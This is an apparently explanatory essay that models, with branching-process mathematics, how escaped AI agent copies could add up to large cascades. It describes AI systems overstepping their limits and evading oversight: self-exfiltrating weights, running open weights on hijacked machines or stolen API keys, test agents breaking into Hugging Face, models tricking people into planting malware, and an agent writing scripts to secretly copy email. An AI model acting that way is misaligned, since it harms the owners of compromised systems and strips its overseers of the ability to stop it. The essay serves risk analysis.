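# How many separate introductions of AI copies add up to the risk of a large cascade

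## What counts as an introduction, a copy and a cascade?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out on a computer and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Most agents run where their operators put them and stop when their operators stop them. People who study loss of control worry about agents that don't stop, especially those that start more agents. A population of such agents could become large because each one starts more than one other, as in a spreading epidemic, or because new agents keep arriving from outside, even if each starts very few.

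The second possibility is easy to underrate because each arrival looks harmless. Suppose that each escaped agent independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of setting off a chain of 1,000 or more agents, and that the agents never become more capable. After 100,000 escapes, the chance that none has set off such a chain is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. That chance is under 10% after 10,000 escapes and 95% after 300,000.

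The sum depends on what counts as one try, and on whether the tries really are independent, so the terms need some care.

### A family of five copies

A *copy* is a running AI system, outside authorised control, that can help start more such systems. A stored file of weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up a model) is not a copy. An *introduction* is the appearance of a copy that no earlier copy started. This happens when an agent escapes, when somebody runs a leaked model, or when a person launches a copy on purpose. The *introduction rate*, λ, is the expected number of introductions in a stated period. A *source* is whatever keeps supplying introductions, such as a public set of weights or a growing fleet of authorised agents. A *successor* is a copy that an earlier copy started. A *cluster* is one introduction together with all its descendants.

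Suppose a copy, A, gets out of a test environment and starts B and C before somebody shuts it down. C fails without starting another copy. B starts D and E, and neither of them starts another. That is one introduction, four successors and a cluster of five. Cluster size counts every copy that ever ran, so this cluster may never have had more than three copies running at once. A *large cascade* is a cluster that reaches a size stated in advance, which is 1,000 copies in the examples. The size is stated in advance because choosing a threshold after seeing the clusters can make almost any of them look large.

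The *reproduction number*, R, is the mean number of successors that one copy starts before it fails or somebody shuts it down. The mean is an expectation over all copies of a given kind in given surroundings, including those whose clusters are still running. In the family of five, the copies started 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0 successors, an average of 0.8. This average illustrates R but is a bad estimate of it, because any cluster that has ended after n copies in total contains n − 1 successors, so its average is below one whatever R was. It also matters how unevenly the successors are spread across copies. In this family, two of the five copies started all of them. *Dispersion*, k, measures this unevenness, and a small k means that a few copies start most of the successors.

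The threshold is one because each generation multiplies the expected number of copies by R, the average number of successors per copy. Starting from a single copy, generation g therefore has R to the power g copies on average. With R at 0.8, the average is 0.11 copies after ten generations and 0.01 after twenty. With R at 1.2, it is about 6 and then 38. When R is below one, copies are *subcritical* and every cluster eventually dies out, though it can occasionally produce a great many copies first. When R is above one, copies are *supercritical*, and a cluster may grow until something limits it or die out by chance in the first few generations.

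### One controller, forty helpers, one copy

AI agents are hard to count because one program may run forty instances of a model at once, restart after a crash and leave copies of the model's weights on three servers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which applies population models from ecology to AI systems, offers a usable rule. Its unit is an active system with a specified model, set of tools, resource budget and way of recording its memory and activity. A unit joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add units. Copying weights, acquiring computing power, or moving or restarting a system adds a unit only if it results in another such active system. A controller and its subagents, the helper instances that do parts of its job, count as one unit when they act as one system.

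Counting machines would give the wrong number of copies where this rule does not. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a study of models spreading over cheap household devices. One of the models, Google's Gemma 4 26B, did not fit on a single Android television box and had to run in pieces across all fifteen, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study. So fifteen machines held at most one copy. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, called the self-replication label something of a misnomer because worms and viruses don't split a model into shards.

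Overcounting would also distort the 63% calculation. Forty subagents share their controller's credentials, and whoever stops the controller stops all forty, so counting them as forty introductions would treat one try as forty independent ones. Counting them as successors would inflate R, because a controller that launches forty helpers and then fails has started no successor.

Crawley and Tanaka also count recruitment, in which an agent that is already running joins in. The word "copy" is therefore slightly misleading, because a recruit need not be a replica of anything. A recruit counts as a successor of the copy that recruited it, provided that it has left authorised control and can help to add others.

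That last condition matters most because it excludes systems that can't take part in setting up another. For example, a strong commercial model might set up a small, freely available one on somebody's server and then lose its own access. If the small model can't take part in setting up another system, the line ends there, and by the definition the small model was never a copy. Crawley and Tanaka base their rule partly on replication tests that check whether a newly established system can repeat the replication task itself. A demonstration that stops after one generation doesn't show whether the new system can do so.

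Their simplest equation gives the same threshold as the family tree. In each interval, a unit's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears. Expected additions per unit are therefore κq and expected losses are μ, so the population grows only if κq is larger than μ. If the risk of loss stays constant, a unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and starts κq/μ successors in that time, which is R. For example, with invented figures of 5% for q, 2 for κ and 20% for μ, a unit lasts five intervals on average and R is 0.5. Doubling the success rate or halving the loss rate would raise R to one.

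That condition doesn't include the number of units, because Crawley and Tanaka assume at this stage that agents work independently. They get their main result by dropping this assumption. If agents succeed more often when there are more of them to collaborate, R rises with the population, so the fact that a small group would die out is little evidence that a large one would too.

### Where a copy can run

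A copy needs a computer, or at least an account on one. Crawley and Tanaka list three arrangements, which differ in practice mostly in who can still switch the copy off.

An agent can transfer its own weights out of its developer's environment and start them on an outside server, where the developer would no longer be able to shut them down. This is usually called self-exfiltration, and Anthropic has studied it in fictional test scenarios. It looks like the hardest route for a leading commercial model, because the weights are large, guarded by the developer, and need powerful hardware to run.

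An agent doesn't need to steal a model's weights if the developer has published them. It can download such an open-weight model and run it on a machine it has broken into or rented. Criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which is called cryptojacking, and Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a precedent. Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders have to find the machines running them.

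In the remaining arrangement, the copy has no weights of its own. It uses a stolen API key, the credential that lets a customer's software call a model on the provider's servers. The copy can then consist of a small program and some memory files, with usage billed to the key's owner. This arrangement requires the least capability and hardware, so a model too weak to steal or host its own weights might still manage it. It is also fragile, because the provider can revoke the key. If many copies depend on one provider, a single decision could end them all at once.

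One family can mix these arrangements, with A on a stolen key and B on public weights. R is then an average over the mix and changes when the mix changes. Crawley and Tanaka avoid this problem by assuming that the proportions of different configurations stay fixed as the population grows. That assumption is reasonable in a minimal model but unlikely to hold in a real population.

### An attack is not a successor

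Much of the 2026 news about "rogue AI" is not about reproduction. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) divides what the phrase covers into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that the first two have happened and the other two remain hypothetical. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system. Breaking out, taken literally, means getting past the limits of the environment in which an operator placed the agent. Full escape would mean running somewhere beyond the operator's reach, and only that is a clear introduction. An agent can break into ten companies from inside its operator's data centre and still be one process, which ends when the operator ends it.

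In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. They ran code on its servers and used a customer's sandbox on another platform as a staging post. They did this without earning money, holding funds or buying compute, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. They then turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting down the runs.

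It is hard to say whether this incident counts as an introduction. Crawley and Tanaka cite it as an example of recruitment, so under their rule it is an addition to a population. There was at least one introduction if "outside authorised control" means doing what nobody authorised, but none if it means being out of reach of the operator's off switch. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel has described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That wording supports either answer, because OpenAI did stop the agents, but only after days in which it had not been directing them. The stricter, off-switch reading seems better for a sum over independent tries, because one operator's decision could end all the agents at once.

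Large numbers of agents can mislead in the same way. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a "fleet" of agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud that tried to get around a map service's anti-bot protections to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. The article doesn't report any agent starting another one outside the operator's control.

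Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, said models in its tests had tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source project. Malware that a model plants counts as a successor only if it brings with it a running AI system that can help start the next one.

### The threat model of 2024 and the record so far

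METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described one route to a large cascade in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). First, a capable model escapes its developer's control or somebody deliberately releases agents. The agents make money, for instance through fraud, and use it to acquire computing power to run more agents. They evade attempts to shut them down, and the growing population does damage. METR looked for a decisive barrier to large-scale replication and did not find one, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. The first step produces introductions, and the middle steps determine R. METR was concerned with a population that sustains its own growth. The number of introductions matters much more when each copy starts an average of only 0.8 successors.

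No self-sustaining population of AI copies was publicly known in late November 2026. Crawley and Tanaka present takeoff as a prediction, since no one had observed it when they wrote. In Anthropic's October study, one model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle from break-in to the next attempt, on emulated devices with an unprotected debugging port. Centrum.cz reports that the company concedes it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading by itself among real consumer devices. Bailey told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to come, but left open what form they would take. In one of the newest cases in the Hindustan Times account, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them.

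ITWeb thinks "self-sovereign" agents are not far off. Such an agent, an idea ITWeb takes from academic work, earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it controls, buys its own compute and replicates. ITWeb argues that an organisation could procure each of these four capabilities today. That may be true, but it does not determine R, which depends on how often the whole sequence works before a copy is lost. A copy also doesn't strictly need to fund itself, since one running on stolen machines or a stolen key doesn't pay for its compute.

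The lack of a known population is decent evidence against a supercritical one that has been running for long, because growth would eventually make it conspicuous, but it is poor evidence about small clusters. Mint reports that the researchers who found the Tencent fleet expect "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". Those would be fleets of misbehaving agents and not necessarily copies, but copies would be similarly hard to detect. If R is well below one, most clusters end after a copy or two, so the lack of a known population is compatible with no introductions or with thousands.

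## How large does the cluster from one introduction become?

When R is below one, most clusters are tiny and a very few are enormous. The standard tool for calculating how few is the Galton–Watson process, which Francis Galton prompted in the nineteenth century by asking why aristocratic surnames kept dying out. It starts with one man, and he and each male descendant have a random number of sons, drawn from the same probabilities, until a generation has none. For AI copies, the introduction is generation zero, its successors are generation one, and their successors are generation two. The number of successors one copy starts doesn't affect the number another starts.

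The process counts generations regardless of whether each takes an hour or a month, and a copy in generation two may start running before a late arrival in generation one. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi applied the process to worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. They found that a worm's ability to keep spreading depends on how many addresses each infected machine tries in total, not on how fast it tries them. Their main example is Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. It picked addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, of which some 360,000 led to a vulnerable machine, so it needed about 11,930 tries on average to find one. If something limits each machine to fewer tries than that, R is below one however fast the worm works. At a limit of 10,000, R is about 0.84,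 and Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that the worm would infect fewer than 360 machines. By the same reasoning, an AI copy that probes slowly to avoid notice has the same R as a fast one, provided it makes as many equally good attempts before somebody stops it.

### The average cluster

Generation g has R^g copies on average, so the mean size of a whole cluster is

m = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

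Multiplying every term by R gives the same sum without its leading 1, so Rm = m − 1 and m = 1/(1 − R). The formula holds only when R is below one, because otherwise the terms don't shrink and the sum is infinite. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009) use the same formula in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* for animal diseases that occasionally infect people.

| R | Mean cluster size | Share of the mean that comes from generation 10 onwards |
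|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |

The right-hand column, R^10, is the share of the average cluster size that comes from generation ten onward. At R = 0.9, the average is ten copies, but almost no cluster is that size, because about a third of the average comes from these late generations, which very few clusters reach. If successors follow the Poisson distribution (explained next), 41% of introductions start no successor at all, 80% of clusters are over by generation five, and only about 8% reach generation ten.

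### How likely is each size?

To find the full range of cluster sizes, not just the average, we need the probability that a copy starts no successors, one, two and so on. Suppose each copy makes many attempts, each with the same small chance of success. The number of successors then follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly j successors is e^(−R) R^j / j!. At R = 0.9, a copy has a 41% chance of starting no successors, 37% of starting one, 16% of starting two and 6% of starting three or more.

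A cluster that ends at exactly n copies contains n − 1 successors. If each copy starts a Poisson number of successors with mean R, then n copies start a Poisson number in total, with mean Rn. The chance that this total is n − 1 is e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / (n − 1)!.

This isn't yet the chance of a cluster of size n, because some of these outcomes could never have happened in one family. Take three copies that start two successors in total, and go through them in order. If their numbers are 2, 0, 0, the introduction starts two copies, neither of them starts any, and the cluster ends at three. If the numbers are 0, 2, 0, the introduction starts nothing and the other two copies never exist. The same goes for 0, 0, 2. Exactly one of the three rotations of the list makes a valid family, and for n copies it is always exactly one in n. Dividing by n gives the Borel distribution:

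P(size = n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

At R = 0.9, a cluster has a 41% chance of stopping at one copy, 15% at two and 8% at three, so nearly two-thirds of clusters stop at three copies or fewer.

For large clusters, the factorial is awkward, and Stirling's approximation replaces it with something easier to read:

P(size = n) ≈ e^(−n/c) / (R √(2π) n^1.5), where c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R)

Larger clusters are less likely for two reasons. The n^1.5 in the denominator makes a cluster ten times as large about 32 times less likely, which is a fairly gradual decline. The exponential term has little effect while n is well below c, but it sharply reduces the probability once n is several times c, so c is roughly the size beyond which clusters become very rare. It is about 5 copies at R = 0.5, 187 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. As R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the mean cluster size grows tenfold but c grows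 about a hundredfold, so the mean gives little indication of how quickly very large clusters become plausible.

At R = 0.9, a cluster of 1,000 copies is more than five times c. The Borel probabilities for clusters of 1,000 or more copies add up to 0.0000099, or about 1 in 100,000. So when successors are Poisson, R = 0.9 gives about the same chance as the one invented for the opening example, where 100,000 escapes made a large cascade more likely than not.

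### A few copies may do most of the copying

The Poisson distribution fits when every copy has the same expected number of successors, which probably isn't true of AI copies. A copy that lands on a network full of devices with an unprotected debugging port, like the emulated ones in Anthropic's household-device study, might start dozens of successors using the same method, while a copy that lands elsewhere may find no usable machine and start none. Stolen credentials would produce similarly uneven results, since most keys give access to little computing and an occasional one gives access to a great deal.

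Copies would also differ in how long they last. If a copy is equally likely to lose its machine at any moment, most copies disappear early and a few run for a long time. If copies start successors at a steady rate, the ones that last longer tend to start more of them, even if every copy is equally capable.

Something similar happens in the model of computer worms in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010), where every infected machine scans at the same rate. Half of the machines never infect another, and over 98% infect no more than five, but a few infect a large number because machines that catch the worm early have longer to pass it on. The result comes from mathematics and simulations in which nobody ever cleans an infected machine, so it is weak evidence about any real outbreak, but it shows that machines equally able to spread a worm can infect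 very different numbers of others.

Epidemiologists usually describe this unevenness with the negative binomial distribution. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* (Zhao, Chong and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is a Poisson distribution whose mean differs between individuals. Each copy's expected number of successors is drawn from a gamma distribution (a family of skewed curves for positive quantities) with mean R. The number it actually starts is then drawn from a Poisson distribution with that expected number as its mean. The dispersion k sets how widely the expected numbers vary, and the variance of the number of successors is R + R²/k. When k is very large, the distribution is close to Poisson. If copies differ only in the random lifetimes just described, k = 1. A value below one requires further differences, such as luckier surroundings for some copies.

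With R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, 79% of copies start no successors, while the 6% that start five or more account for 70% of all successors. If the number of successors per copy followed a Poisson distribution with the same R, only about 0.2% of copies would start five or more.

For now, a k of 0.1 for AI copies is a guess, because nobody can estimate k without a population to observe. Diseases offer a rough comparison. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, estimated an R of 0.30 and a k of 0.36 from 125 clusters of human monkeypox infections in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The 95% confidence interval for k ran from 0.14 to 2.57, so even with close monitoring, it was unclear whether transmission was extremely or only mildly uneven.

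When k is small, the negative binomial also implies that a large share of individuals have almost no chance of passing anything on. Zhao and colleagues consider this unrealistic for infections. They split R into a fixed part that everybody shares and a variable part, which fitted data on COVID-19 and SARS better. The negative binomial may be more realistic for AI copies, because a copy without a reachable target has no chance of spreading. But if every copy has some modest fallback, such as renting a cheap server, the split version would be better. At R = 0.9, the split version would put the chance of a large cascade between the Poisson figure and the one for k = 0.1.

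### The same average, 150 times the risk

The rotation argument didn't depend on the Poisson distribution, so it works here too. Blumberg, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling scenarios for mitigating outbreaks in congregate settings*, use it to calculate how often a single infection brought into a prison or nursing home dies out by itself. For negative binomial successors, the chance of a cluster of exactly n copies is

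P(size = n) = (1/n) × Γ(n − 1 + kn) / [Γ(n) Γ(kn)] × (k/(R + k))^(kn) × (R/(R + k))^(n−1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When n is a positive whole number, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. The mean cluster size is still 1/(1 − R), because the sum over generations used only the average number of successors.

At R = 0.9, the mean cluster size is therefore 10 copies whether successors are Poisson-distributed or very uneven. The chance that one introduction reaches 1,000 copies is about 1 in 100,000 with Poisson successors and about 155 in 100,000 with very uneven ones (k = 0.1). The second chance is more than 150 times as high. These figures and those in the table below are illustrative. They come from the two formulas with assumed values of R and k, not from measurements of any AI system.

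| R | Chance of 1,000 or more copies, Poisson successors | Chance of 1,000 or more copies, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | effectively zero | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 650 |
| 0.95 | about 1 in 660 | about 1 in 260 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 150 |

At R = 0.5, uneven reproduction makes a cluster of 1,000 copies far more likely, but the chance is still only 1 in 2 quadrillion. At R = 0.9, it raises the chance a great deal, about as much as increasing R to 0.95 would if the number of successors followed a Poisson distribution. At R = 0.99, it makes a cluster that size less likely.

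The reversal comes from two opposing effects. When reproduction is uneven, more introductions produce no further copies, but the surviving clusters can grow much larger because one prolific copy can add dozens of others in a single generation. At R = 0.9, Poisson clusters rarely get far past 187 copies, while k = 0.1 raises that limit to about 1,900, so the larger reach easily outweighs the early failures. At R = 0.99, the Poisson limit is already about 20,000 copies, well above a target of 1,000, so the larger reach adds little and the early failures matter more. Superspreading therefore makes large outbreaks more likely only at sizes that clusters would rarely reach if copies spread evenly.

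Unevenness also concentrates the copies in a few large clusters. At R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, clusters of 1,000 or more are about 0.15% of all clusters but contain about 29% of all copies. With Poisson successors, clusters that large contain about 0.1% of all copies. At k = 0.1, a few hundred introductions could easily include no cluster of that size, and their average cluster size would then probably be nearer 7 than the expected 10. Somebody judging from those introductions would underestimate how much copying to expect.

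### Most introductions fail even when R is above one

Above the threshold, bad luck can still finish a cluster while it is small. Let q be the chance that a cluster eventually dies out. It does so if each of the introduction's successors founds a line that dies out, and each of these lines has the same chance q of doing so. With j successors, the chance is q^j. Averaging this over the Poisson probabilities gives q = e^(−R(1 − q)). In terms of the survival probability s = 1 − q, this becomes

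s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

Zero always solves this equation, and when R is one or less it is the only solution, so every cluster dies out. When R is above one, there is also a positive solution, which is the chance that a cluster survives. At R = 1.1 that chance is 17.6%, so about 82% of clusters still die out. The chance of survival rises to 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2.

Unevenness also makes early failure more common here. Arinaminpathy and McLean give the chance of extinction from a single case as 1/R, which corresponds to k = 1. At R = 1.1, the chance of survival is then 9%, but with k = 0.1 it falls to 1.7%. A population of AI copies could therefore be supercritical even though about 98 of every 100 introductions die out.

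Clusters that die out at R = 1.1 have the same spread of sizes as subcritical clusters at R = 0.906, with a mean of about 11 copies. This is because R affects the relative chances of different sizes in the Borel formula only through the product R × e^(−R), which is the same at both values. This makes it hard to estimate R from clusters that have ended. With Poisson successors, the only visible difference is that 18% of clusters at R = 1.1 don't die out.

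### Three assumptions behind the formulas

All of these results assume that R stays fixed, targets never run short and copies don't affect one another. Each assumption can fail, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

R might vary from one cluster to another, and averaging it before using the formula can hide almost all of the risk. Suppose that 99% of introductions involve a weak model with R = 0.5 and 1% involve a strong one with R = 0.99, and that each model starts only copies of itself. With Poisson successors, the chance that an introduction leads to 1,000 copies is about 1 in 6,000, nearly all of it from the strong model. If we used the average R of about 0.5 instead, the calculated chance would be practically zero.

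R might also change within a cluster. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an infection that begins with an R of zero in humans and can mutate, in three steps, into one with an R of 2. The intermediate forms had an R of 0.1. In one run, the infection took off only after 6,173 introductions, and only 0.16% of outbreaks exceeded two cases, so the small clusters gave almost no warning. A copy that installed a stronger open-weight model for its successors would make a similar jump, and a formula with a fixed R can't give the chance of that happening.

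A shortage of vulnerable machines makes clusters smaller. A thousand infected machines would have been less than 0.3% of those vulnerable to the Code Red worm, too few to slow it. But if AI copies depended on a flaw in only 5,000 reachable machines and picked targets at random, 1,000 occupied machines would cut an R of 0.9 to 0.72. Blumberg and colleagues use the branching formula only for the early stage of an outbreak, then switch to a model in which the number of people who can still catch the disease falls. In the monkeypox data, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found fewer long chains than any of their fitted models predicted. They suspected household structure was the reason but couldn't confirm it from the data. They also warned that treating transmission as independent of cluster size becomes more dubious as R nears one, where the formulas predict the most large clusters.

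Copies could hinder one another by attracting attention. A cluster of three might go unnoticed, while one of 300 leads people to patch systems, block accounts and look for the remaining copies. Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss rate constant but suggest letting it vary with population size to allow for this. Their main concern is copies that help one another. In their illustrative example, a population of 16 collaborating agents has half the success rate it needs to sustain itself, which is equivalent to an R of 0.5. R reaches one when about 463 of the same agents are running together. Every formula above would be wrong once enough copies in that population were running at the same time, because it would treat their cluster as subcritical at any size.

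## How many copies does a steady stream of introductions produce?

One introduction leads to 1/(1 − R) copies on average, itself included. A stream of λ introductions therefore leads to

expected total = λ/(1 − R)

At R = 0.9, one year's 1,000 introductions lead to 10,000 copies in total, counting the 1,000 introduced and their 9,000 successors. Some of those successors start after the year ends. If the stream has been steady for long enough, late successors from earlier years make up the difference, so about 10,000 copies also start within any one year.

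Expected values add even when the events depend on one another, so the average total is the same whether the 1,000 introductions arrive evenly, all arrive in one week or share a single cause, as long as they don't change one another's R. The dispersion parameter k doesn't affect the average either, because it doesn't change the mean cluster size.

The total is very sensitive to R, though. The same 1,000 introductions give 5,000 copies at R = 0.8 and 100,000 at R = 0.99. If R differs between models, the overall total is the sum of the totals for each model. Suppose again that 99% of introductions involve a weak model with R = 0.5 and 1% a strong one with R = 0.99. The 990 introductions of the weak model lead to 1,980 copies and the 10 of the strong model to 1,000, for a total of 2,980. Using the average R of about 0.505 would give only 2,020.

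### Ten thousand a year may mean one at a time

The average number of copies running at once is the number that start per day multiplied by the average number of days a copy lasts, a rule from queueing theory called Little's law. In this example, 10,000 copies start per year, or about 27 per day. If each lasts a day on average, about 27 are running at a time.

If copies are introduced one at a time, independently and at random times, the chance that none is running is e^(−A), where A is the average number of clusters still alive. This is a special case of the general formula for groups of newcomers that Mitov and Yanev (2025) give in *On a class of critical Markov branching processes with non-homogeneous Poisson immigration*. The table is based on the assumption that a copy is equally likely to fail at any moment and starts successors at a steady rate while it runs. Under this assumption,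 a cluster at R = 0.9 lasts on average about 2.6 times as long as a single copy.

| Average life of a copy | Average copies running | Average clusters alive | Share of the time with no copy running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| One day | 27 | 7 | 0.1% |
| One week | 192 | 49 | practically none |

All three rows have 1,000 introductions and 10,000 copies a year. If copies last an hour, a check at a random moment would usually find none. If they last a day, a check would nearly always find some, but the number would vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 around an average of 27.

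### Adding arrivals to the family tree

These figures come from a branching process with immigration, in which each generation consists of the successors of the previous generation plus a random number of newcomers. *Some Dissimilarity Measures of Branching Processes and Optimal Decision Making* uses the version where the numbers of successors and newcomers follow Poisson distributions to study decisions about possible pandemics.

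*Supercritical Markov Branching Processes with Non-Homogeneous Poisson Immigration* (Hyrien, Mitov and Yanev, 2013) starts from a 1957 model by the mathematician Sevastyanov, in which newcomers arrive at a constant average rate. Mitov and Yanev credit Durham, and Foster and Williamson, with first letting the inflow change over time. Much of the later work is about cells. For example, Hyrien and Yanev describe models of certain cells of the central nervous system, where stem cells are an outside compartment that keeps supplying new cells.

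The model in *Subcritical Sevastyanov branching processes with nonhomogeneous Poisson immigration* (Hyrien, Mitov and Yanev, 2017) is the closest match to subcritical AI copies. It covers populations where R is below one and the rate of introductions varies over time. Unlike many older models, it lets an individual's number of offspring depend on its lifespan, which suits AI copies because how long a copy lasts affects how many successors it starts.

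Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies this kind of model to AI agents. The paper is a November preprint by a single independent researcher and has not had peer review, but this part of the algebra is short enough to check by hand. Its basic equation for the expected number of copies is

U(t+1) = bU(t) + F(t)

U(t) is the number of copies in generation t. The multiplier b is the average number that each copy contributes to the next generation, and it equals R when every copy has ended by then. F(t), which Cadotte calls the production flux, is the number of introductions that join the next generation.

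Take b = 0.9 and a constant inflow of 100 introductions per generation, starting with no copies. The first generation has 100. They leave 90 successors and another 100 copies arrive, which makes 190. Those leave 171, and with the next 100 arrivals there are 271. Each generation would shrink by 10% without the inflow, so as the population grows it loses more copies each time. At 1,000 copies it loses 100 and gains 100. With any constant inflow, the population settles where losses equal arrivals:

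U = F/(1 − b)

The number of copies gets halfway to its steady level in about seven generations and 90% of the way in 22. Every cluster eventually dies out, but new ones keep replacing them. In one of Cadotte's calculations, strong suppression reduces a population from 1 unit to about 0.06. The population cannot fall below 0.02, because that much arrives from outside every generation.

If the introductions stopped, the population would die out gradually. Starting from 1,000 copies at b = 0.9, the expected number falls below 100 after 22 generations and below one after 66. The original 1,000 would lead to another 9,000 copies on average.

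The value of b depends on the time step. Suppose that each day a fifth of copies fail and the average copy starts 0.18 successors. A copy then lasts five days on average and starts 0.9 successors over its life, so R is 0.9. But each copy contributes an average of 0.8 + 0.18 copies to the next day, so b is 0.98. Using 0.9 in a daily equation would make the steady population five times too small. Cadotte's *burden*, the sum of U over all time steps, also depends on the time step because it counts a copy once for every step in which it is present. With a daily step, it measures the total number of days that copies run, not the number of copies that ever ran.

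### A growing fleet that leaks a fixed share

An introduction has to come from somewhere, and the source itself may be growing. Cadotte's example is a coding agent that may copy itself to work on large tasks in parallel. A small fraction of these authorised agents start others outside the authorised environment. He models this with two equations:

H(t+1) = aH(t)

U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t)

H is the number of authorised agents, a is their growth factor and c is the average number of introductions per authorised agent in each generation. Ecologists would call this a source–sink model, because one population keeps supplying another that would decline on its own.

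Suppose a fleet of 100,000 authorised agents grows by 10% per generation, one agent in 1,000 leaks a copy each generation, and b is 0.9. These figures are invented, and 10% would be very fast growth if a generation lasted a day.

| Generation | Authorised agents | New introductions | Successors of earlier copies | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 121,000 | 110 | 90 | 200 |
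| 5 | 161,000 | 146 | 364 | 510 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 236 | 887 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 673,000 | 612 | 2,690 | 3,300 |
| 30 | 1,745,000 | 1,590 | 7,120 | 8,700 |

With a fleet of constant size, the number of copies would level off at 1,000. In this growing fleet, it passes 1,000 in generation 10 and keeps growing, even though each cluster has at most a 12% chance of surviving for 20 generations after its introduction. The number of copies eventually grows by 10% per generation, the same rate as the fleet. The copies' share of the fleet therefore settles at c/(a − b), or 0.5%, and an operator who tracked only that share would miss the growth in their number.

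The growth comes entirely from the increasing number of introductions. If copies never started any successors, there would still be about 1,590 of them in generation 30, growing by 10% each generation. Reproduction makes the population about 5.5 times as large without changing its long-run growth rate. That factor is below the ten copies per introduction that λ/(1 − R) gives, because most introductions in a growing stream are recent and their clusters haven't finished. If the fleet grew little during the life of a cluster, the factor would be close to ten and the population would stay near the steady level for the fleet's current size.

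Cadotte reports that Hyrien and his co-authors had already shown in 2017 that a subcritical population can grow when its inflow rises exponentially. Cadotte's main additions are the application to AI agents and a way to account for the burden.

How well the model fits real agents depends largely on whether c stays fixed. An operator that learned from each escape might lower c, but c could also rise if newer agents were better at escaping. With the fleet growing by 10% per generation, c would have to fall by about 9% per generation to keep the number of introductions constant. Cadotte proposes an experiment that would vary the inflow, the reproduction of copies and the strength of removal, but he hasn't run it.

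### An inflow that fades too slowly

Introductions might also become rarer over time. Adding up the equation over all generations gives

total burden = (U(0) + F(0) + F(1) + F(2) + …)/(1 − b)

The total number of copies is again λ/(1 − R), but λ now counts every introduction that ever happens instead of one year's. As long as b is below one, the total is finite only if the introductions add up to a finite number, so it isn't enough for them to become rarer over time.

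Cadotte's example is an inflow that falls as 1/t. If there are 1,000 introductions in the first period, there are 500 in the second, 333 in the third and 250 in the fourth. The inflow tends to zero, and so does the number of copies at any one time. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum, so the cumulative number of copies eventually passes any limit.

The 1/t inflow has an infinite total, but that total grows slowly. Starting at 1,000 per generation, it brings about 5,200 introductions in the first 100 generations and about 9,800 in the first 10,000. An inflow that also starts at 1,000 but falls by 10% per generation has a finite total of 10,000, yet its running total stays higher for more than 12,000 generations, or about 34 years if a generation lasts a day. Cadotte's condition is therefore correct but a bad way to choose between policies, since the inflow with the infinite total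 could easily be the safer one for decades. A limit on introductions over a stated period would be more useful.

### Opportunities, escapes and burden

The recurrence needs a figure for introductions, which nobody sets directly. Cadotte breaks it down into the number of opportunities for an unauthorised copy to appear and the chance that each one produces it. If there are at most N opportunities on average, each has at most a chance ε of producing an unauthorised copy, and each such copy adds at most d to the expected burden, then

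expected burden ≤ B₀ + N × ε × d

B₀ is the burden without any escapes, which is zero if the burden is a count of copies. For example, ten million agent tasks a year, with an escape chance of one in 10,000, produce 1,000 introductions. The mean cluster size at R = 0.9 is ten copies, so the ceiling is 10,000 copies.

The opportunities don't have to be independent, because Cadotte's proof takes them in order and allows the chance and the added burden to depend on everything that has happened before. But ε and d must be high enough to cover every such history. If one escape reveals a method that other agents can use, ε has to include their improved chances. Similarly, d has to account for clusters that would shrink alone but grow together because their copies help one another. Estimates of ε and d made when little is happening may be far too low.

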